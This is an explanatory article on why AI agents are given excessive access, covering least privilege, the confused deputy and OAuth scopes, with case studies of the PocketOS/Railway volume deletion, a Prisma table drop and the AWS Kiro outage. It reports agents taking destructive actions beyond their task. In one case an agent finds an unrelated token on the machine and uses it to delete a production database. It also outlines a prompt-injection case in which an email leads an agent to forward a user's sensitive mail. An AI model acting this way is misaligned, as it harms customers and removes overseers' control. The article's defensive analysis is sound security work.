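# Why AI agents are given too much access: administrator rights, shared roles and what goes wrong

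## How an AI agent gets its access, and what counts as too much

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or a cloud service. The model itself only produces text. To read a customer record or restart a server, the software around it must present a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Someone decides in advance what an agent's credential allows, often hastily. Working out what each agent needs takes time, so many organisations run agents with administrator rights, with the rights of the engineer who started them, or under one role (a named bundle of permissions) shared by many agents. Granting more permissions than the job needs is called over-permissioning.

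People and ordinary programs were being given more access than they used long before AI agents existed. In a July 2026 post on securing agents, Microsoft argued that organisations are now deploying agents faster than they adapt their identity and access controls. Microsoft sells such controls, and much of the public evidence on excessive access comes from companies that also sell them, or from parties to a dispute over a particular failure.

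### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for one customer's open orders. The program that runs the model, often called the host, sends the model the request and a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes. The model produces a structured call, such as the name of a database tool and the customer's number. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text the model works from, where it can influence the next call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the call as the point at which a system should decide whether to allow an action.

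The host usually reaches the data through a tool server. Many of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 version of the standard's authorization rules, requires the host to attach an access token to every request made over the web, even within one session. The server checks that the token is valid and was issued for that server, and refuses it if it has expired. If the token's scope (the limits on what a credential can do and on which resources) is too small, the server should return an "insufficient scope" error that lists the scopes the operation needs. The host can then request a token with broader scope. However, the standard makes authorization optional, and tool servers on the user's own machine take whatever credentials the machine's settings supply. The tool server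 may also hold a second credential for the database or mail provider behind it, which that database or provider checks separately.

None of these checks compares the call with what the user asked for. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether policy allows it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular action. If the token permits deletion, the database will carry out the agent's delete request even if the user didn't ask for it.

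### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent may have its own identity, an account that the organisation created for it alone, with its own permissions and its own name in the logs. It may instead act for a user through delegation, with some or all of that user's rights. Or it may run on a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. In practice, the team often gives the agent the existing key to a service account that other programs already use.

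Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named human owner, rather than a shared secret or a reused service account. It also reports that teams often cannot tell whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. The question tends to come up after an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorized the action.

Any of these arrangements can give an agent narrow or wide access. An agent with its own account may be an administrator, while an agent working for a senior manager may hold a token for a single folder. The choice of identity matters most when it removes a limit that somebody was relying on. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the risk list of the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a tool that should open the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with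 access to everybody's. The agent can then fetch documents that the user isn't allowed to see.

### Least privilege and effective authority

Security engineers measure an agent's access against the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wrote that the principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Levchenko's slides for a university computer security course, *Principles* (2017), still reproduced the page four decades later.

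It is hard to know in advance what access an agent needs for its job. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, observe that a general-purpose agent serves many tasks, so a fixed set of permissions large enough for all of them will usually exceed what any one of them requires. Even for a single task, the permissions needed may depend on a plan the agent has not yet made when somebody grants the access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them.

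Parkinson and colleagues represent a permission as a pair of an operation and a resource, such as "read" and "repository A". The agent's effective authority at a given time, E, is the set of all pairs it can carry out, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. If N is the set of pairs the task needs, over-permissioning is the part of E that lies outside N.

In the paper's running example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, a service that stores code in repositories, with an older type of token that covers all of the user's repositories. The token gives the assistant access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools on that repository. If the user has 50 repositories and each tool counts as one operation, the assistant has access to roughly 2,000 pairs of operation and repository (E), but the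 task needs only two (N).

A list of the permissions an organisation has granted usually understates the access an agent actually has. The agent may find a key in a configuration file, call a tool server that holds a broader credential than its own, or pass work to another agent with different rights. Parkinson and colleagues note that credential issuers can measure only the authority they issued, and describe reliably accounting for the rest as an open research problem. Permissions also add up across systems. In Microsoft's example, an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look low-risk at each connection but still combine data and actions in ways that nobody approved as a whole.

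### Five practices that leave agents with too much

An anti-pattern is a common fix that causes the problem it seems to avoid. Five recur with AI agents, and a single deployment can easily have several.

Granting administrator rights gives the agent a role that covers nearly every operation in an account, usually including permission changes. This stops the "access denied" errors that hold up a new project. Microsoft calls it the fastest way to create long-term risk when a team does this to unblock a pilot and never trims the role afterward. Trimming the role later is hard because the errors were also the team's best record of what the agent needed.

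A role shared by agents with different jobs can grant too much access even if nobody involved is an administrator. The role has to contain every permission that any of the agents needs, so each agent also gets permissions that only the others need, and adding an agent can widen the access of all the existing ones. Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit, for example, uses one broad role for every agent. Sharing the key itself is worse, because agents that share a key can only be held accountable as a group. Saltzer and Schroeder defined the holder of an authorization as "the unit of accountability" in a computer system. Microsoft warns that sharing a key also makes revocation slow and incomplete.

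When an agent inherits a person's rights, it runs inside that person's login session and can do whatever the person can. This requires no setup, and the organisation has already approved the rights. But it approved them for a whole job, done by an employee whose judgment it had some reason to trust, while the agent needs them for only one task. The logs may also record the agent's actions under the person's name. OWASP instead recommends that the user sign in through OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access without giving it a password, and grant the minimum scope.

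The credential itself can also be too broad. Some services don't offer narrowly scoped tokens, so a token made for one job can do everything, as the company PocketOS found with its hosting provider, Railway, in April 2026. Other services offer narrow scopes, but the software requests all of them. Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a host that receives no guidance from the server requests every scope on the server's published list, on the grounds that a general-purpose program cannot judge which ones matter. This is harmless if the list is short. MCP's *Security Best Practices* lists several common mistakes, including publishing every possible scope on that list, using wildcards such as "full-access", and bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later permission prompts. According to the same guidance, users turn down consent screens that ask for too much, and revoking a leaked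 broad token interrupts every workflow that depends on it.

Standing access means permissions, broad or narrow, that stay in force between tasks and can last for years. It saves requesting access for each task, but even if an agent works only ten minutes a day, someone who steals its credential can use it at any hour. Often nobody decided to make the access permanent. Microsoft says that temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice", and suggests keeping the agent's identity stable while putting time limits on its higher privileges.

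Broad access is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a team creates a cloud account for a morning's test, fills it with invented data, gives the agent administrator rights in it and then deletes it. Designing a narrow role would take more work than recovering from the worst accident. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and agents should delegate tasks to one another, likewise accepts standing permissions for routine work with low stakes and reversible results. But this exception depends on the agent's effective authority. If someone has left a key to the production database in the test account, the agent can reach production too, and deleting the account won't undo any damage there.

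### The confused deputy and prompt injection

One way excess permissions do harm has been known since 1988 as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* tells what its author, Hardy, called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory that also held the billing records. Its engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in one file there, so they gave it permission to write to any file in the directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

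Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler could not specify which authority to use for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output.

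The story also shows a limit of least privilege. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have directed the debugging output to the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Narrow permissions reduce the damage a confused program can do, but it can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has.

Prompt injection causes a similar confusion in agents. Someone places text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on an outsider's content with the user's authority. In their example, the agent has permission to read an email inbox, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. The Tymshare user could only supply a file name, but whoever writes an injection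 can ask in plain language for anything the agent's tools can do.

It is harder to say how often prompt injection succeeds in practice. OWASP's August 2026 list ranked it first among risks to language-model applications, and excessive agency, its term for agents with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth place to third. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that OWASP acknowledged prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and attributed the low number of incidents to teams' efforts to stop it. That may be right, but the public count would also be low if the attack were simply rare. The ranking is evidence of what practitioners worry about. OWASP advises assuming that an injection will eventually get through and restricting what the model can do when it does.

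### Why an agent differs from a script with the same key

Conventional software can have this problem too, as Hardy's compiler did, but an agent's actions are harder to know in advance. In conventional systems, as Zhou and Zhang describe them, programmers set the pattern of calls in code and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent assembles its sequence of actions at run time, from text that mixes instructions with what it has observed.

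Suppose a nightly script holds an administrator key and copies one table. A reviewer can read the script and see that it never deletes anything, so the permission to delete goes unused unless the script has a flaw or somebody steals the key. An agent given the same key and told to keep the copy up to date might decide to delete a copy that looks damaged, and no reviewer can rule this out by reading code. Harmful actions don't require an attacker, and OWASP lists a badly worded but innocent prompt, or just a poorly performing model, among their usual triggers. The script's code gives a good idea of what it will do, so its permissions are a second line of defence, whereas preventing damage by an agent depends much more on its permissions.

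### An example: summarising a mailbox

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise each day's incoming mail. The agent needs to read only that day's messages in one mailbox. The table compares this need with two of the scopes an application can request for Gmail, the narrower of which is gmail.readonly.

| Operation | Needed for the summary | Read-only scope | Full-mailbox scope |
|---|---|---|---|
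| Read today's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read all older messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write and send messages | No | No | Yes |
| Permanently delete messages | No | No | Yes |

Even the read-only scope gives the agent more access than it needs. Enprivacy's *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, a vendor's setup guide, explains that this is the narrowest scope that shows the text of messages, since the next one down returns only headers and labels, but it opens the whole mailbox. The tool that fetches the messages must therefore restrict the agent to one day's mail, and the restriction holds only as long as the agent cannot access the token.

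An application can end up with the full-mailbox scope for ordinary reasons. Google tells developers to request it only if their application must delete mail immediately and permanently. But Google's *Restricted Scopes* also lists every use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the older protocols that many mail programs rely on, under that scope. Automation software can also add permissions the user didn't ask for. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the user forum of the automation tool n8n, a user who wanted read-only access found that sign-in failed unless he granted everything. Another user explained that the built-in Gmail connection adds the scopes for modifying and composing mail. This is only one thread, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

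OWASP uses the same kind of assistant to show how the extra access in the table can cause harm. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent, while summarising it, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. OWASP lists three ways to prevent this: choosing a mail tool that has no send function, connecting it with a read-only scope, or having the user press "send" on every message. The read-only scope has the advantage of not depending on the agent's behaviour. Nylas, a company that sells email connections to developers, notes that the mail provider itself rejects any call outside the token's scope, including an attempt to send. The agent might still produce a misleading summary, or leak the text through another tool, such as a web browser, if it has one.

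The number of mailboxes an agent can reach matters as much as the number of operations it can perform. An administrator can authorise an application for the whole organisation so that employees don't each have to sign in. With Google's version of this, domain-wide delegation, an agent that summarises one person's mail could read everyone's. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can limit an application's mail permission to a list of mailboxes, but someone has to know that the setting exists and decide which mailboxes to include.

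## PocketOS, April 2026: a token made for one job that could delete everything

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms and other rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, by sending a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted it. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or deliberately given it the credential it used.

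The two main accounts come from people on opposite sides of the dispute. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when the data was still missing and he had already contacted lawyers. His company had stored the credential and kept no recent backup elsewhere, so he had reason to stress his suppliers' faults. Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also promotes the company's products for agents. The accounts largely agree on what the agent did, but differ on why the credential was so powerful and what happened to the backups.

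### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before they go live, when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage where Railway keeps a database. It needed a Railway API token to do that, the key a program presents when it sends Railway instructions. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine.

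The agent then sent Railway one instruction, "volumeDelete", with the token and the volume's identifier. The request didn't specify staging or production. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

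In Parkinson and colleagues' terms, the token became part of the agent's effective authority as soon as someone saved it where the agent could read it.

### How the data came back

Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

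The deleted data could be recovered. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and credited Cooper, who "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed the 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane got in touch. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, though his customers still spent a weekend without their recent bookings.

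Crane believed that the backups were stored inside the volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion also removed Railway's records of the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, but he doesn't say which copy it used for PocketOS. Crane's belief was reasonable for a customer, since Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's guide to database backups also explains that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume itself.

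Another customer had made the same API call eleven days earlier. The support request *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer meant to delete one of two conflicting volumes and mistakenly deleted the one that held production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The thread ends there, with no sign that anyone tried the disaster backups. So at least one person at Railway knew that the API lacked this protection before the PocketOS deletion, and a person could lose data in the same way as an agent. PocketOS may have got its data back partly because Crane's post reached the chief executive.

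### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote a passage listing the rules it had broken. According to the passage, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane presents it as the agent's admission, "on the record, in writing".

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers a question like Crane's by generating text from the conversation so far, which by then included its instructions, the deletion and a demand for an explanation. It would be likely to produce an apology that went through the instructions one by one, whatever had led to the call. The guess about staging fits the facts, but so do other explanations, such as the model never taking the difference between the environments into account. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab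 published a log of the agent's steps before the deletion, which would be better evidence because it would show whether the agent had looked up which environment the volume belonged to.

The passage is more useful for the rule it quotes, because Crane says the wording is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion even though its purpose did.

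### Was there a narrower token?

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses a company uses instead of the ones its host assigns. He says Railway didn't warn him when he created the token that it could also delete volumes. He also says that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", meaning it has the unrestricted access of the main administrator account on a Unix computer.

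Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist and that this one had the widest scope available, the whole account. He attributes the choice to Railway's process rather than to carelessness. The process didn't make it obvious which scope to pick, he writes, and "the path of least resistance" led to a token that could do more than the job required.

The documentation partly supports each of them. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token covers all the resources of one workspace (a team's shared area), and a project token works only in one environment of one project. Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment or resource. He was nearly right that they could not be limited by operation, because neither an account token nor a workspace token lets its creator allow domain changes while forbidding deletions.

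Railway also issues tokens through OAuth, and its *Scopes & User Consent* describes viewer, member and admin levels for them. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a user called brezzy1337 asked why a token that could create services could not delete them. A Railway employee replied that it must be an OAuth token, which needs an admin scope for deletions, and that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely".

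Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" without naming it. The table compares the options for Crane's purpose.

| Credential | What it covers | Could it manage custom domains? | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access | Yes | Yes |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Probably | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
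| Project token | One environment of one project | Unclear | Probably not |
| OAuth token, member level | Workspaces or projects the user selects | Probably | Probably not |

The project token is the obvious candidate, but the documentation is least clear about it. Railway's *Deploying with the CLI*, a guide to its command-line program, restricts project tokens to "deployment-related actions", such as deploying code, redeploying it and viewing logs. Managing domains isn't listed, but Railway presents the list as partial. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* explains how to add a custom domain but doesn't specify which kind of token the request needs.

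In *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user called seanbnu could deploy code and read logs but got an error when adding a custom domain. Another user, who was not a Railway employee, suggested that the command-line program had picked up a project token, and said that project tokens cannot attach custom domains. That may well be true, but the same session could show who was logged in, which weakens the diagnosis because, according to Railway's documentation, a project token cannot look up a user's name.

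In August 2026 alialmatrafi reported in *Public API* that they couldn't get any token to work when trying to register customers' domains automatically. The user said Railway's support recommended an account token, the broadest kind. But the user was testing the tokens with a request for their own name and email address, which needs an account token anyway, so the advice may have had nothing to do with domains and doesn't confirm that they require the broadest token.

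A project token probably could not have done Crane's job, though Railway has not confirmed this either way. If it couldn't, the next narrowest token he could have created in the dashboard was a workspace token. Railway now advises customers to treat a workspace token "as equivalent to workspace admin access", and it would also have allowed the production volume to be deleted. A member-level OAuth token looks like the best fit, but Railway designed OAuth for outside applications that act on behalf of users. To get one, Crane would have had to register an application and build a sign-in flow just to change a few domains from the command line. Abdelwahab's "path of least resistance" may have been the only practical option for this job.

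### Would fixing one failure have been enough?

The agent could not have deleted the volume without an overly broad token, but other things also had to go wrong for PocketOS to lose data.

Railway would have refused the call if the token had been unable to delete volumes or had worked only in staging. This is the strongest argument for narrower scope, but it depends on the agent stopping at the refusal. The agent had already responded to one obstacle by searching the machine for a credential, and a second search might have found another credential.

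Storing the token where the agent could not read it would also have prevented this particular call. But signing in to Railway's command-line program also leaves a credential on the machine, and Railway recommends this method in its instructions for AI agents to coding agents that work there. One customer in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, was therefore too optimistic in telling others they should be fine as long as they had no production key "in a random file". Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions whether PocketOS's machine held a command-line login.

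A delay on deletion would have saved the data, though it would not have stopped the agent. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. If the API had done the same, Crane, who raised the alarm within ten minutes, could have undone the deletion that afternoon, before the Saturday customers arrived. A delay like this only protects against deletion of the whole volume, so it wouldn't help if an agent with the database password emptied the tables inside it.

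Separate backups would have limited the loss, though they would not have prevented the interruption. With a daily copy held outside Railway, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. Railway and PocketOS share responsibility for the lack of separate backups. Crane has a point that a backup that disappears with the original is hardly a backup. But Railway had published this limitation, which Crane quotes, and PocketOS could have exported copies of the database.

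The incident would not have happened if the agent had followed the intention behind its written rules, but PocketOS could not make sure that it would. The company was already paying for what Crane calls the industry's most capable model, and it had explicit safety rules in its project settings. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering production environments, and Crane doesn't explain why they failed to stop this one. A rule that named API calls as well as git commands might have worked, and one incident can't show how often such rules succeed. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the token and in the API that receives it.

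### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway changed its API to hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. Railway's *Changelog #0288* gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Abdelwahab says Railway also delayed deleting the backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each type of token gives. The 48-hour window would have saved PocketOS's data, and it protects customers even if they never read the announcement.

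Railway has done less about the tokens themselves. As of December 2026, its documentation still lists account, workspace and project tokens, and describes no way to choose which operations an account or workspace token allows. brezzy1337 had asked for read-only tokens, create-only tokens and lists of permitted operations in the same post, before receiving the employee's explanation. The OAuth levels are the nearest equivalent.

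A reply in *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread begun by mariocodesforfun, suggests that a token inherits the role of the user who creates it. As a workaround, a team could therefore add a separate user with limited rights and create the agent's token from that account. Railway's guide to locking down production projects describes an Editor role that can deploy code and change project settings but cannot take destructive actions such as deleting services. The guide doesn't specifically mention volumes, so a team would have to test whether the role can delete them.

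The same guide says to give every token the smallest scope that works and never to put an account token in a shared automation system, but it suggests account tokens for personal scripts on the user's own machine. That was sound advice when only the user and the user's scripts read the files there. Coding agents now run on the same machine and often have permission to read the same files, which is how the agent at PocketOS found its token.

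Railway prefers agents to connect through its MCP server, which Crane had warned used the same unrestricted authorization as the API. Abdelwahab describes a narrower authorization, with short-lived tokens, no token files on disk and a sign-in page where the user selects the workspaces and projects to share. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has shared that project, so he goes too far when he concludes that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue".

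### A database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

Three months later, a developer lost a production database to an agent that had been given access deliberately. Most of what is known is second-hand, from reports of the developer's Reddit post. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes a personal project in which Claude Opus 5 was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's structure. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of the structure, and gave the production database's address where Prisma expected a disposable "shadow" database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that backups restored only part of the data, and that the developer had let the agent run commands on the live database without restricted roles or manual approval.

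The agent apparently never issued a delete command. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without confirmation. A person approving commands one at a time could easily have approved this one, since its stated purpose was only to compare. A database login without the right to drop tables would have blocked it. Madden writes for Prisma's maker and is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, so he has an interest in blaming the old design. But he also acknowledges that giving an agent production credentials is bad practice, and writes that "lots of us do it anyway", particularly on small projects, "because it's convenient".

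## AWS, December 2025: an agent working with an engineer's own rights

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down after AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. People who spoke to the Financial Times said AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Amazon says the engineer's permissions caused the outage and the AI's involvement was incidental.

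Outsiders can check very little of this. The newspaper's February 2026 story relied on anonymous sources. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that several AWS employees had concerns about automation without human oversight. Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro, which it sells by subscription. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it.

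### Two accounts of one outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* is the fullest open summary of the newspaper's story. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of resources the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, and that the engineers didn't need approval from a second person, which AWS would normally require. Jacobs adds that three employees described an earlier outage involving Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool.

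In a rebuttal published the next day, Amazon blamed "user error" and a "misconfigured role", and argued that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

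Most of the two accounts can be true together.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours, one customer-facing system | "Brief", Cost Explorer only, one region | Only over how serious it was |
| Deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirms nor denies it | No |
| Permissions | The tool had the operator's permissions | The engineer's permissions were too broad | No |
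| Approval | No second person had to approve | Peer review became mandatory afterwards | No |
| Earlier event | Q Developer was involved in another outage | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS | Apparently |
| Cause | Engineers let AI tools act without intervention | User error, not AI | Yes |

Amazon's description of the affected area as one region of 39 is accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it is the more flattering version. The statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes the same region as one of two in mainland China, which sounds larger. Amazon's statements give no duration to compare with the 13 hours. A spending report could easily be unavailable for that long in one region without anybody contacting Amazon about it.

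TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address the deletion. Amazon was listing the story's inaccuracies and had good reason to include the most damaging detail if it was wrong, so the omission is weak evidence that the newspaper's sources were right.

The earlier event is much less certain. According to The Decoder, Amazon at first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and AWS mentioned safeguards added after "these events", in the plural. In its later rebuttal, Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. These statements are consistent if Q Developer disrupted an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS, but Amazon hasn't explained which system it was.

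### What an engineer's rights leave to the engineer

An agent can inherit a person's rights without anybody deciding that it should. According to AWS's guidance on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, coding assistants such as Kiro take their credentials from the developer's machine. The developer names a set of AWS credentials in a settings file, or the agent runs AWS commands in a shell, which can use the credentials already there. Unless the organisation prevents it, developers often choose their administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. AWS can mark requests that pass through the tool servers it manages, so a policy can, for example, stop agents from deleting resources while still allowing people to do so. This doesn't work when the agent uses the shell. Amazon hasn't disclosed how Kiro obtained its access in December.

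Organisations give engineers broad rights partly because they expect engineers to leave most of those rights unused. In the AWS guidance, a developer's role may allow every operation on the company's stored files because the developer recognises production data and can judge what to delete. The role doesn't include that judgment, so an agent with the same role can use its permissions "without human judgment at machine speed".

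An engineer's hesitation is one of the informal checks lost when an agent does the work. An engineer who considers rebuilding a live service knows that customers are using it and that managers will want an explanation if it stays down, so they have reason to look for a smaller repair or wait for a quiet hour. A model may also stop and ask. Kiro does so by default, but users configure which actions it can take, so an organisation that relies on these requests for approval has to make sure nobody turns them off.

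Colleagues provide another check. People tend to tell others before taking down something they depend on, and somebody may ask why. But an agent's plan may appear only in a session window that nobody is reading. AWS's usual requirement for a second approval made this check mandatory, but according to the Financial Times's sources, it did not apply to the engineers in either incident.

People also work more slowly. Someone who removes an environment piece by piece has time to see an alarm after the first deletion, while an agent, as AWS points out, can make thousands of calls in seconds. Slowness is probably the least dependable of the three checks, because a person can do as much damage with one command. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days before the PocketOS incident used the same API call as the PocketOS agent. Nobody has published how long Kiro's deletions took,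 so speed may not have mattered in the AWS case.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer outside Amazon also lost these checks. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it began destroying the live version, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had mixed up what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that by letting the agent make and execute the changes from end to end, he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. His explanation is more credible than most in this field because he was criticising his own conduct and had no product to defend.

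Michael Scott, security chief of the data-access company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that an agent should not automatically get all of its user's access, because it can find ways to do a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Immuta sells controls for limiting such access, but AWS, which had to explain the December incident, gives customers much the same advice. Its *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity and puts organisations that reuse roles across agents and people at the lowest.

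The same guidance warns that an agent that takes on a user's role "collapses the audit trail". If Kiro used the engineer's role directly, AWS's access logs may show the engineer deleting the environment. This arrangement makes almost anything the agent does look like user error.

### Testing "user error, not AI"

Amazon's phrase combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

Both sides accept that the role was too broad. "Misconfigured" suggests that somebody departed from the intended setup, but the Financial Times's sources say AWS normally gave AI tools the operator's permissions. The engineer may have had more access than the job required, and Kiro may have been given all of that access when its task required only part of it. Correcting the engineer's role would still have left Kiro with everything the corrected role allowed. That could have included permission to rebuild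 the environment, since somebody at AWS has to be able to do it.

It is less clear that a user made the error. By default, Kiro requests approval before acting, so an engineer presumably either approved the deletion or had allowed Kiro to proceed without approval. Amazon hasn't disclosed which. If an engineer read the request and approved it, that was an ordinary mistake of judgment, made on the agent's bad advice. Turning off the requests would instead have been a mistake of trusting the agent's judgment, and the quality of that judgment would be part of the explanation. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which fits the second possibility better. In either case, whoever set up the role, possibly someone else, also contributed.

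This uncertainty also weakens an argument in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026). Huang writes that Amazon's engineers authorised a tool to help with coding, and that nobody authorised it to judge that deleting a production environment was the right repair. This describes inherited rights well, but it assumes that no engineer approved the deletion, and whether one did isn't public.

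Amazon is right that other tools, and people, could have misused the role. AWS had a far larger outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget.

A dispute over Amazon's retail website in March 2026 also suggests that people don't always catch an agent's mistakes, even when they have the chance. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

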